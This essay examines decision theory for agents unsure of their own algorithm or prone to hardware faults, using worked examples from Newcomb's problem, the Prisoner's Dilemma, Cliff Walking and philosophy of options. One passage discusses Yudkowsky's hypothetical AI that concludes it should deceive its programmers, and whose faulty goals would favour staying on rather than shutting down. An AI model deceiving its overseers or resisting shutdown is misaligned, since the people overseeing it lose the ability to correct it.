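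With the same figures and p = 0.8, pressing has an expected value of 200 points. If the agent could first run a reliable test of its own algorithm, it would press only when it ran A1, and would expect 0.8 × 1000 = 800 points. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 600 points for the test, provided that it would not press if the test showed that it ran A2.

### Whether a confused agent can follow the rule

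One participant objected that the situation makes no sense, because an agent that calculates its decisions according to A1 is running A1. Psy-Kosh answered that the agent calculates them according to A2 and falsely believes that A1 would always give the same outputs. The critic then asked how an agent without access to its own program could explicitly run timeless decision theory. The critic argued that the theory is a definite algorithm, so an agent this confused either isn't running it or isn't the thing that runs it. Psy-Kosh agreed that this was true of the original theory and wanted to change it for that reason, since an agent may have partial access to its code, or access to something that it only thinks is its code.

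The reply is fair, but the new rule is an algorithm too, and a fault can damage it like any other. The averaging works only if the part of the agent that averages is intact. The candidates the agent considers should therefore be versions of itself that share this part and differ elsewhere. If A1 and A2 were simpler algorithms that didn't average, an agent that averaged over them would be running neither of them.

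But if A1 and A2 both contain the averaging procedure, their outputs are unlikely to be independent. They differ at one step, and on many inputs neither will reach that step. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* raises the general problem, and the two-group example shows what it can do to a choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an algorithm that, by supposition, outputs something other than what it really outputs, and asks how that should affect other algorithms. In the example with gains and losses, let r be the probability that the second algorithm's output follows whatever the agent supposes the first one's to be. Pressing is then worth

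p(1000 − 3000r) + (1 − p)(1000r − 3000)

When r is 0, this is the earlier formula, with its threshold of 0.75. When r is 0.25, the agent has to be about 92 per cent sure that it runs A1 before it should press. Once r is above one third, pressing is a mistake even for an agent that is certain it runs A1, because too many A2 systems will press as well. When r is 1, all 2,000 systems act together and pressing loses 2,000 points whatever p is. An agent therefore needs to know how closely its candidate algorithms agree, as well as how likely each one is. Psy-Kosh allowed for related algorithms with related outputs, but the post gives no method for working out the relation.

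### Where to perform the surgery

SilasBarta had a more technical objection about which node the agent sets when it considers an act. The two had begun their exchange under *Decision theory*, a post on causal graphs in which surgery on a node means ignoring whatever normally influences it. Arrows lead into the selector from the innards and from the abstract algorithms. If an agent in Newcomb's problem treats its choice as setting the selector, it cuts these arrows, and with them every path between its act and the prediction. The contents of the opaque box then no longer vary with its choice, so it takes both boxes. SilasBarta concluded that the agent must really make its choice at the innards, but added that this would leave only a weak link between act and prediction, because there are so many possible algorithms.

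Psy-Kosh replied that the agent chooses the output of the abstract algorithm it ends up computing. That output has arrows to the agent's selector and to the selector in the predictor's model, so surgery on it changes both. But the agent has to perform this surgery on the output node of whichever algorithm it runs, without knowing whether that is A1 or A2. Psy-Kosh planned to draw all the possible surgeries on one diagram, treat them one at a time, and weigh the outcomes, but called this a crude hack.

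SilasBarta suggested a tidier way to draw it, using a twin network, which contains two copies of the same variables. Balke and Pearl introduced these networks in 1994. In the party example, one copy represents the real party and the other an imagined party that Ann attends. Both depend on the same hidden variable for Bob's behaviour, so anything learned about his mood at the real party also applies to the imagined one. SilasBarta proposed using one copy for each of the agent's two possible identities. The agent sets A1's output in the first copy and A2's in the second. A common parent holds the probability that each copy is the right one, and the agent averages over the outcomes in both. An agent with more than two candidates needs more copies, and *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) confirms that such networks can in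 general be extended this way.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor has a perfect copy of A1 and that the outputs of A1 and A2 are unrelated. In the first copy of the network, the prediction follows the agent's choice, so one box is worth $999,000 more than both. In the second, the agent's act depends on A2 while the prediction still depends on A1, so both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one. Overall, the advantage of taking one box is

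$999,000p − $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p − $1,000

The agent should take one box whenever p, the probability that it is running A1, is above 0.001. If the predictor foresees the act whichever algorithm the agent runs, p doesn't affect the choice. One reader pointed out that problems with such a predictor are therefore a poor test of the proposal.

The twin network therefore answers the objection about the lost link. It lets the agent keep track of several operations at once, but it doesn't make any of them easier to define. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains an operation on an algorithm's output as imagining that every existing instance of the agent's source code had compiled differently. People can often picture the result, but working it out from observation requires solving the open problem that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The agent has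 to solve this problem once for each algorithm it might be.

SilasBarta came to agree that timeless decision theory assumes away the agent's uncertainty, and admitted that the graph drawn to include that uncertainty was no longer consistent with the theory.

### Whether the probabilities stay fixed

Psy-Kosh's formula uses the same p for every act, although some acts may be more typical of one algorithm than of another. Suppose p is 0.8, A1 presses the button in half of such situations, and A2 always presses it. An observer who saw the machine press the button would lower the probability of A1 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.75.

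The agent, however, is only supposing that it presses. In Psy-Kosh's graph, the selector determines which output reaches the world, and no arrow leads from an output back to the selector. Surgery on an output therefore leaves p unchanged. An evidential agent would reject this reasoning because it treats its act as evidence about itself. It would also have to redo the calculation from the start, because the group without a link to the agent dropped out of the earlier formula only by adding the same amount to both options. If p depends on the act, those amounts are no longer the same.

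Keeping p fixed has a drawback. If the agent knows that A2 always presses, the formula still includes a term for what would happen if A2 didn't press, which is mathematically impossible. The agent might try to avoid this by leaving out any algorithm that could not produce the act it is considering. It would then evaluate pressing with p at 0.8 and not pressing with p at 1, as if it could turn itself into A1 by not pressing. Keeping p fixed avoids this mistake, since the agent's choice doesn't determine which algorithm it runs. The agent should still change p in response to evidence that arrives before the decision, such as a failed self-test.

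### When the other player is only partly similar

The two-group example contains a thousand systems that depend on the agent's exact algorithm. One sceptic in the discussion under the post thought that nobody would ever meet such a system. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm do give the same output for the same input, but the sceptic called this "perfectly useless", arguing that no two people run the same algorithm and that any smaller procedures they share get lost among all the ones they don't. Another participant noted that even exact copies stop being equivalent once each knows which copy it is, because they then have different information and may reach different decisions.

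Psy-Kosh answered that algorithms can be related without being identical, and that an agent can take the strength of the relation into account. The sceptic responded by working out how strong it would have to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose that the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability 1/2 + e, whichever move that is. The two options are worth:

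Cooperate: 3(1/2 + e) + 0(1/2 − e) = 3/2 + 3e

Defect: 1(1/2 + e) + 5(1/2 − e) = 3 − 4e

Cooperating is better when e is above 3/14, which means the players must match more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71 per cent. The sceptic translated this into 0.137 bits of evidence, a measure of how much less uncertain a 5/7 chance is than a fair coin toss. The sceptic doubted that a slight resemblance between two people would provide even this seemingly small amount.

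The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. In these terms, the agent should cooperate when the probability of a match is above

(T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the sceptic's payoffs this is 5/7. With the million-dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, it is 0.5005, so even a very slight resemblance would be enough. In *A Case for Cooperation*, Alice also plays against her own clone in exactly the same environment, the opposite extreme from the sceptic's stranger. Their moves always match, so she can only get R or P, and cooperating is better in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

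The calculation assumes that the probability of a match is the same whichever move the agent makes. Yudkowsky pointed out in another discussion that two moves can match even if neither depends on the other. The other player might be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it, which matches every agent that defects and won't change if the agent cooperates. So the agent needs to know how often the other player's move would change with its own, and it may not be able to learn this from a record of past matches.

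One can separate the two by supposing that a share s of the other players run the agent's algorithm and always make the same move as the agent, while the rest ignore the algorithm. How large s must be then depends on what the rest do.

| What the other players do if they don't share the algorithm | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3s | 1 | 1/3 |
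| Cooperate half the time | 1.5 + 1.5s | 3 − 2s | 3/7 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 − 4s | 1/2 |

The middle row is the sceptic's case, since a share of 3/7 produces a match 5/7 of the time. To justify cooperating, the agent needs a larger share of copies of itself among generous strangers than among hostile ones, because it gains more by defecting against someone who cooperates regardless.

The table also applies to an agent that is unsure which algorithm it runs. Suppose the other player certainly runs A1, the agent runs A1 with probability p, and the outputs of the agent's other candidate algorithms are unrelated to A1's. Then p takes the place of s. An agent that is 60 per cent sure it runs A1 should cooperate in all three rows, and one that is 40 per cent sure should cooperate only if A1 would otherwise defect. If the agent is also unsure which algorithm the other player runs, s becomes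 the probability that they both run the same algorithm, whichever one that is.

The sceptic's doubts seem reasonable when the agents are people. The sceptic found it implausible that one person's decision to be more charitable should mean that other people have just decided the same. Psy-Kosh claimed this only to the extent that they reach their decisions by related methods. People differ so much that this extent may be small, and with the sceptic's payoffs a small extent isn't enough. But machines running copies of one program could easily exceed every threshold in the table, if faults are rare and the copies receive similar inputs.

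## The view that an agent should choose the algorithm least harmed by its own errors

Psy-Kosh's agent weighs the algorithms it might be running but can't influence which one it is. SilasBarta, the other party to the 2009 exchange, proposed an agent that has some influence because it chooses which algorithm to attempt, knowing that its own faults may turn the attempt into something else. A clumsy cook choosing between a soufflé and a stew is in a similar position. A perfect soufflé might be the better dinner, but she will probably make mistakes, and a stew is more likely to be edible despite them.

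### Choosing what to attempt

In SilasBarta's causal graph, the agent's innards influence which algorithm it attempts and which hardware failures it suffers. Together, these determine which algorithm it implements, which in turn determines the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor observes the innards and the attempt but can't be sure how the attempt will turn out.

The agent performs its surgery on the attempt, which cuts the arrow from the innards to the attempt but leaves the arrows from the attempt to the act and to the prediction. Attempting to take one box is therefore still associated with finding the million in it. SilasBarta thought that hardware errors would be too rare to change the guess of a predictor who only wanted to be right as often as possible, though they might matter to a predictor who had a reason to err on one side.

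*Decision theory* also describes agents that perform the surgery on their innards, and these agents take one box too. But an agent that imagines having different innards may also imagine away its faults, like a weak-willed person who plans her week as if she had a strong will. SilasBarta's agent instead asks what would follow if it attempted each algorithm with the innards it has.

To answer this, it needs a degradation distribution, which gives the probabilities of the algorithms it may implement for each algorithm it might intend. Let D(B | A) be the probability that the agent implements B when it intends A. SilasBarta described the rule in words, but in symbols the value of intending A is

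V(A) = Σ D(B | A) × E[U | intends A, implements B]

The sum runs over every algorithm B that might result, including A. The agent intends the algorithm with the highest value. The intention appears inside the expectation because a predictor may respond to what the agent attempts as well as to what it does. If every attempt succeeded, D(A | A) would always be 1 and the agent could treat its algorithm as known.

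Psy-Kosh's formula also averages over algorithms, but its probabilities stay the same whatever act the agent considers. In SilasBarta's rule, the probabilities depend on what the agent picks, so an agent using it can prefer an algorithm that is hard to corrupt. Psy-Kosh's formula addresses the possibility that the agent's reasoning has already gone wrong, while SilasBarta's rule addresses the possibility that what the agent is about to try will go wrong. An agent concerned about both could use both sets of probabilities.

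### Corrupted hardware

SilasBarta's main example came from Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). Yudkowsky suggests that evolution has shaped people to seek power for reasons they sincerely believe are unselfish and then to use it for themselves. A young revolutionary believes that he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace. He has no secret plan to enrich himself, but he has inherited this tendency from ancestors who had more descendants because of it. His impression that everyone would benefit if he seized power is therefore poor evidence that they would.

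Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that forbids the warped behaviour. For the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. This sounds contradictory, and "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" would be easier to accept. But corrupted hardware makes people's conclusions look to them like plain facts, so Yudkowsky expected them to answer that in their case cheating really would benefit the tribe.

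SilasBarta restated this in terms of intended and implemented algorithms. Someone who intends to cheat only when it benefits the tribe will probably end up cheating when it benefits themselves. Someone who intends never to cheat, even for the tribe, will more likely end up following the rule "don't benefit yourself at the tribe's expense", which still fits their values.

Yudkowsky considers this consequentialist reasoning, which judges things by their results. The agent compares the results of different ways of deciding, rather than of individual acts, and finds that it does harm when it lets the ends justify the means.

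### Warped judgement and weak will

Suppose the treasurer of a village fund intends to break its spending rules only when that helps the village. If her judgement is warped, she may conclude that the village would benefit from her having a new car, and take the money. This is misidentification, because she believes she has kept to her own rule. She may instead see that the car would help only her and decide to leave the money alone, but then take it in a moment of weakness. In that case, a post-decision process has interfered with a sound decision.

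Yudkowsky's essay is about warped judgement, but one participant in a related discussion described the problem as interference after the computation. Newcomb's problem excludes such interference, since the agent can assume that it will do what it chooses. A degradation distribution covers both warped judgement and interference because it only relates what the agent intends to what it implements.

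Warped judgement and weak will need different remedies, however. A strict rule helps against warped judgement because the treasurer no longer has to judge whether the village would benefit, only notice that the money isn't hers. It helps against weak will only if she finds it easier to keep than the flexible rule, and she may not. A dieter who has sworn off sugar completely may give up after a single biscuit. A time lock on the cash box would stop the treasurer from taking the money in a moment of weakness, but if she sincerely believes that the village needs her to have a car, she will still believe it when the lock opens. Philosophers who count only decisions as options also dispute whether an agent should treat its predicted weakness of will as a reason at all.

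### When a strict rule is better

Suppose that "cheat only when it helps the group" is worth 10 if the agent keeps to it and −40 if it decays into selfish cheating. "Never cheat" is worth 5, because the agent gives up the cases in which cheating would have helped. It decays into selfish cheating 5 per cent of the time, so its expected value is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−40) = 2.75

If q is the probability that the flexible rule decays, its expected value is

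10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

| Chance that the flexible rule decays | Value of the flexible rule | Value of "never cheat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.75 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.75 |
| 14.5% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 20% | 0 | 2.75 |
| 30% | −5 | 2.75 |

The flexible rule is worse than the strict one once its chance of decay exceeds 14.5 per cent, but only because the strict rule decays less often. If both rules decayed equally often, the flexible one would be better at every rate below 100 per cent, since it is worth more when the agent keeps it and no less when the agent doesn't. So an agent that learns it is unreliable has reason to adopt stricter rules only if it also has evidence that strictness would make it more reliable.

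A rule's value also depends on what it decays into. SilasBarta expected the strict rule to decay into something nearly harmless. If a decayed "never cheat" were worth 4 instead of −40, the strict rule would be worth 4.95, and the flexible rule would be worth less than that once its chance of decay exceeded 10.1 per cent.

### A program that allows for its own random moves

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is a software version of a standard exercise, adapted from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The program moves one square at a time around a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The program loses 1 point for every ordinary move and 100 points for stepping onto the cliff, which also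 sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17.

For each square and each direction, the program keeps an estimate of the total reward to come. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but one time in ten it picks a direction at random, so a program walking along the edge will sometimes step off it. Designers include this randomness because a program that always made the move that looked best might never discover a better one.

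Sutton and Barto compare two ways of learning the estimates. After each move, both methods adjust the estimate for that move towards the reward it brought plus the estimated value of what comes next:

Q-learning: R + max over a of Q(S′, a)

Sarsa: R + Q(S′, A′)

R is the reward, S′ is the square the program has reached, and Q is the current estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best next move a, whether or not the program makes it. Sarsa uses the value of A′, the move the program makes next, which may be random. Q-learning therefore estimates how well the program would do if it always made the best move from then on, and Sarsa estimates how well it will do when some of its moves are random.

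Q-learning learns to walk along the edge and occasionally falls off because some of its moves are random. Sarsa learns a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per trip, although Q-learning's path is the best one for a program that makes no random moves. If the designers gradually reduce the random moves to zero, both methods settle on the path along the edge.

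The longer path is better while the random moves continue, as a rough calculation shows. On the edge path, 11 of the 13 moves start next to the cliff. Each has a 2.5 per cent chance of going over it, since a tenth of moves are random and a quarter of those go towards the cliff. The chance of falling before reaching the goal is therefore at least 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24 per cent. After a fall the program faces the same risk again, so it falls about 0.32 times per completed trip and loses about 32 points as a result. The path along the top row takes four more moves but avoids most of this loss.

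A variant called Expected Sarsa comes even closer to SilasBarta's rule. It averages over all the moves the program might make next, weighted by how likely the program is to make each one. If the program moves at random one time in ten, the intended move has a weight of 92.5 per cent and each of the others 2.5 per cent, which is a small degradation distribution. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues explain in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that using this knowledge of the program's own randomness makes its updates less noisy and lets it learn faster. In their tests on the cliff task, Expected Sarsa did better than both other methods at every learning rate over the first 100 trips.

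The random moves come between the program's choice and its act, so they resemble weak will more than warped judgement. Ordinary Sarsa also has an advantage that few agents share. It doesn't need to know how often it slips, because the harm from slipping lowers its rewards. But it learns about that harm by falling off the cliff, and a revolutionary can't seize power hundreds of times to learn how it usually turns out. Yudkowsky relies instead on what happened to other people, and says that historical statistics on untrustworthy reasoning seem to justify the prohibitions.

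### Trembling hands and archangels

Game theorists also study players who make mistakes. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 point if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed testing such equilibria by assuming that each player's hand may tremble and pick any option by accident. If the other player picks A by accident once in a million games, choosing A is worth a millionth of a point on average and choosing B is worth nothing, so B is no longer the best choice. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player's strategy stays best against some pattern of trembles as these become ever rarer.

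Because Selten's trembles shrink towards zero, they can only break ties between options that would be equally good without them. They could never justify giving up a rule worth 10 for a rule worth 5. The argument from corrupted hardware requires such a trade, so it needs errors that don't shrink towards zero.

In games with several moves, Selten's players also guard against their own later mistakes. A player who can have 10 points now, or choose later between 10 points and nothing, takes the points now because she might later choose nothing by mistake. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, players allow for other people's mistakes but ignore their own future ones, so the same player may wait. Selten's player resembles Sarsa in this respect, and van Damme's resembles Q-learning.

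Two readers of *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* were reminded of the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no bias towards itself, who can work out in every case which act would do the most good. People lack the time and information for this and are good at deceiving themselves in their own favour. Under Hare's two-level utilitarianism, they should therefore usually follow fairly simple principles they have firmly absorbed, and reason more like the archangel when they have the leisure to choose their principles or when two principles conflict.

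Hare selects principles by what happens when people accept them, which may differ from what would happen if people followed them perfectly. SilasBarta's agent similarly values an intended algorithm by what it is likely to become. Bernard Williams objected to such theories on the grounds that people can't wholeheartedly hold a principle while also regarding it as a device for producing good results. If he is right, understanding the purpose of "never cheat" may make the rule harder to keep. In the earlier example, a rise in the rule's chance of decay from 5 to 10 per cent would reduce its value from 2.75 to 0.5.

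### Redoing the calculation

An agent that knows about its corrupted hardware could try to include the corruption in its calculation, and cheat if cheating still comes out ahead. Suppose that breaking the rules would really help the village in one situation out of a thousand. The treasurer recognises all of these situations, but she also sees a benefit in 2 per cent of the others. When she sees a benefit, the probability that it is real is

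0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.048

or just under 5 per cent. She should therefore act on her judgement only if the benefit, when real, is about twenty times as large as the harm done by a mistake. If she could carry out this calculation reliably, she wouldn't need a strict rule. The calculation would nearly always tell her to leave the money alone, and would let her make the few exceptions that are worthwhile.

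However, the agent's numbers come from the same mind as her original judgement. A distortion in her thinking that makes her see a benefit may also make that benefit look twenty times as large as the harm, or convince her that she is rarely wrong. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky responds to the proposal to redo the calculation by asking why reasoning about one's own reasoning should be immune from corruption.

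Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI whose programmers haven't finished building its goals. If it concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with the goals. He would want it to shut itself down automatically at that point, without first calculating whether that is a good idea, because a calculation based on faulty goals would probably favor staying on. He thought that an AI that understood it was unfinished might keep this rule even while rewriting its own code, since it could foresee that a later decision to deceive would probably be a malfunction. He admitted that he hadn't worked out the mathematics.

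Adopting a rule to guard against its own errors only works if the AI's judgement is sound at the time. The same is true of people, and Yudkowsky warns them not to wait until they are tempted before asking whether they have outgrown their ethics. People whose judgement is distorted only by temptation can choose their rules in a calm moment, but if it is always distorted, their choice of rules will be too.

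Yudkowsky mentions one possible sign of such a distortion. The people who told him they were smarter than their ethics always argued for more lenient rules. If their errors had been random, some should have argued for stricter ones. This evidence is anecdotal, and people who want stricter rules may be less likely to announce that they have outgrown the old ones. But someone who kept a written record of the exceptions they made could look for the same pattern without trusting their judgement about any single case.

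Even an unbiased agent can overvalue its choice if it uses the same estimates to choose an option and to value it. When many options are equally good and the estimates are noisy, the option with the highest estimate is usually one that the agent has overestimated. In one test, a program could end a game with 0 points or continue to a square with many possible moves, whose scores varied widely but were worth −0.1 points on average. Continuing was always a mistake, but Q-learning at first preferred it because some of the moves had scored well by luck. Hado van Hasselt proposed double learning, which keeps two sets of estimates based on separate experience and uses one to pick a move and the other to value it. This almost eliminated the problem.

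The treasurer could ask a colleague for a second opinion. If the colleague is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently, a benefit they both see is real about 71 per cent of the time, compared with just under 5 per cent when the treasurer judges alone. If the colleague always makes the same mistakes as the treasurer, the second opinion adds nothing.

### When the judgement is right

Strict rules do harm when they override a correct judgement. Yudkowsky considers the injunction never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, on the grounds that you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right that you should murder them. He tests it on a case from the Second World War, when Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them but agreed to ignore them when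 Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, but decided that this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank, and twenty-nine survived. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn the decision, although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

Philosophers can also stipulate that the agent's judgement is right, as in the familiar example where pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others and nothing else will. Yudkowsky suggests a human could reply that nobody with corrupted hardware can be certain of that. But he calls this reply a dodge, because people do have to make such choices. Any legal system, for example, involves an implicit choice about how many innocent people to imprison in order to catch the guilty. He doubts that he could endorse an injunction that was binding whatever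 a person knew.

SilasBarta's rule doesn't support absolute injunctions either. If the flexible rule in the earlier example were worth 30 when kept, instead of 10, it would remain the better choice until its chance of decay reached about 39 per cent. High stakes can therefore justify flexibility, but a warped mind is also likely to exaggerate the stakes. Yudkowsky's doubts about absolute rules conflict here with his distrust of recalculation, and he doesn't give a general method for deciding when an exception is large enough to be worth the risk.

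### Minds with the opposite warp

Yudkowsky also imagines minds that overestimate how much they harm others when they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The rule would be worth having even if one of them occasionally took too much, just as humans accept that a cautious person will sometimes pass up a theft that would have done more good than harm.

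On this view, the best rule therefore depends on the direction of the agent's errors and isn't always a strict one. An agent that knows it is biased, but not in which direction, can't correct for the bias. If a kitchen scale is off by 50 grams in an unknown direction, adjusting the reading by 50 grams is as likely to double the error as to remove it.

Yudkowsky thought the tendency to be corrupted by power was a specific biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in the code of a well-designed AI. He was therefore willing to let such an AI make exceptions that he would not allow himself. One reader asked whether the tendency came from the peculiar history of human evolution or would arise among any competing agents, in which case competing AIs might develop it too. Yudkowsky's shutdown rule allows for AIs with a different fault, caused by mistakes in their design. Under SilasBarta's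 rule, the origin of a fault matters only as evidence of how the fault will change what the agent attempts.

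## The view that an agent chooses only its decisions, not its acts

SilasBarta's agent chooses among attempts, because what it attempts may differ from what it does. Several philosophers have reached similar views by asking what an agent's options are. The formula for expected utility doesn't settle this, because it gives a value to any proposition. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) gives the example that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, a proposition that has a very high expected utility but that nobody can choose now.

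The obvious answer is that an agent's options are the acts it can perform. Hedden's hiker Jane, who can ford the creek but doubts it, shows why this won't do. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, a detour upstream is worth 6, and a soaking downstream is worth −50. The expected utility of fording the creek is the average value of the outcomes given that she fords it, and if she fords it she stays out of the rapids. Fording is therefore worth 10 however much she doubts herself, and it beats the detour. If she instead considers trying to ford the creek, with probability p of success, the value is

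10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

which is better than the detour only if p is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. The calculations in Newcomb's problem with a faulty arm avoided Jane's mistake by comparing decisions instead of acts.

### Pollock's conditional policies

In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) uses the term "action omnipotence" for the assumption that agents can always perform the acts they choose among. In his example, he would rather go to a film than stay at home with a book, but he would have to take a bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The risk of a strike doesn't lower the expected value of going to the film, because that value covers only the cases in which he gets there.

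Decision analysts usually respond by replacing "go to the film" with "try to go to the film". Pollock thinks trying raises the same problem. He argues that picking the option with the highest expected value is reasonable only if the agent is certain that it can try each option and that it will succeed if it tries. In his view, no options meet this condition. Simple movements don't, because a finger can be paralysed. Decisions may not either, because an addicted smoker who says he has decided to stop may be unable to decide that. Even trying can be impossible. Someone who believes she has just watched a wooden block burn to ash can't try to paint it red, even if the fire was a trick and the block is safe. Some time also always passes between a decision and the act, so an agent that knew its present state of mind perfectly could still be wrong about what it will be able to try when it has to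 act.

Pollock therefore changes the formula instead of the options. Multiplying the value of an act by its chance of success would leave out the costs of failing, such as a back injury from a boulder that won't move. The value of trying includes those costs, but it leaves out the chance that the agent won't be able to try, as when an enemy may destroy an aeroplane before anyone can use it. Multiplying the value of trying by the probability of being able to try goes wrong in another way. Suppose an agent will receive $10 whatever it does. Option A would add another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the agent will be able to try it. Option B would certainly add $1. A is clearly better, yet half of $20 is $10, which is less than the $11 from B. The mistake is to discount money that the agent will get anyway. Pollock's formula counts only what the attempt adds:

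EU(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil, given that the agent can try A)]

"Nil" means doing none of the alternatives. A is now worth 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5, and B is worth $1. Both terms in the brackets are calculated on the assumption that the agent can try, because being able to try may itself be good news. For example, anyone who can try to twirl a $20 bill must have one, but gains nothing by twirling it.

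Pollock proves that the formula ranks acts exactly as ordinary expected value ranks policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A, and otherwise do nothing". On his account, an agent that chooses an act is adopting such a policy. The value of trying covers everything that might result, including doing something else by mistake, so the policy's value accounts for what a degradation distribution describes and also for the chance that the attempt never starts.

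The contested premise is that nothing meets the condition of certainty. Hedden and Schwarz both look for options inside the agent's mind that do.

### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden is interested in what people ought to do in the light of their beliefs. Suppose a woman gives a friend with a headache some pills that she has good reason to take for painkillers, but they are rat poison. In one sense she did what she ought to have done. Hedden thinks this kind of "ought" should guide people, support fair praise and criticism, and predict what rational people will do. He argues that it can do so only if options meet three requirements:

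- The agent is able to take the option.
- The agent believes that she is able to take it.
- Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

To defend the requirement of sameness, he imagines that Jane has a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires who isn't strong enough to cross the creek. Neither woman can tell by reflection which one she is. If fording the creek were an option only for Jane, and both women turned back, Jane would deserve criticism and her twin wouldn't, even though they had the same thoughts and did the same thing.

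If options are acts, they can't meet all three requirements. If they are the acts an agent can perform, Jane has an option she doesn't believe she has. If they are the acts she believes she can perform, an overconfident twin ought to do something impossible. If they are the acts she knows she can perform, two equally confident twins have different options when only one of them is right. Hedden concludes that options are decisions, such as deciding to ford the creek.

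This conclusion also depends on the premise that people's own beliefs and desires determine what they can decide. Hedden supports this premise with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes this view plausible. Somebody offers you a large sum to decide now to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a while. You get the money if you make the decision, whether or not you drink. You expect you would change your mind before drinking, so it seems you can't make the decision or win the money.

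Treating decisions as options also means counting the effects of deciding. One of Hedden's characters believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but spares those who oversleep. Staying home might look good on average, if oversleeping is the most likely cause, but deciding to stay home looks terrible. Pollock had used a similar case to argue that the effects of deciding are a poor guide to what to do. His wife might be angry if he decided to run for Congress, but she might get excited if he actually ran. Hedden's treatment seems better for someone who is still deliberating, because Pollock can't run on purpose without deciding to, and so can't avoid the effects of that decision.

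The premise about what people can decide is contested, and Hedden himself considers an objection to it. The objection uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a demon that watches a person's brain and intervenes if it detects that the person is about to make a certain decision. The person then can't make that decision, and nothing in their beliefs or desires explains why. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to people in this position, because the demon has taken away the capacities that would make them subject to those demands.

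### Koon's dying duplicates

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, imagines a gambler who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel will redirect his thoughts if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets, so the angel does not intervene. On Hedden's original reply, nobody could criticise him, because the angel would have blocked one of his possible decisions. That seems wrong, since he was free to invest. Hedden later limited the excuse to cases where someone would block the decision that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that would stop the gambler from investing. It would still be irrational for him to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets, so the demands of rationality still apply to him. His options therefore depend on the imp as well as on his own mind.

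A more general argument does without demons. It uses the requirement of ability and a weaker version of the requirement of sameness, in which two agents must match in their whole inner mental state. Its steps are:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate who dies immediately afterwards, for example because of a lightning strike.
2. The duplicate can't carry out any option, because even making a decision takes time.
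3. An agent that can't carry out any option doesn't have any.
4. Agents in the same mental state have the same options.
5. Therefore no agent ever has any options.

The conclusion is absurd (Koon exempts only godlike beings that can act in an instant), so at least one premise must be false. Koon thinks the only supporting premise open to serious challenge is that decisions take time. Hedden has said elsewhere that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide, but people do need time, so they would still have no options. Koon keeps the link between options and ability, because without it people might be at fault for failing to cure cancer last Tuesday. Koon therefore rejects the remaining claim, that mental duplicates have the same options.

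Hedden could try to exclude the dying duplicate, as he excluded people watched by demons, by saying that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone with no time to meet them. This is easier to accept than excusing the gambler, because the duplicate has no remaining choices to get wrong. But then no agent can tell by reflection whether the demands apply to it, and Hedden wanted to avoid that kind of dependence on outside facts. The angel and the imp would also remain a problem.

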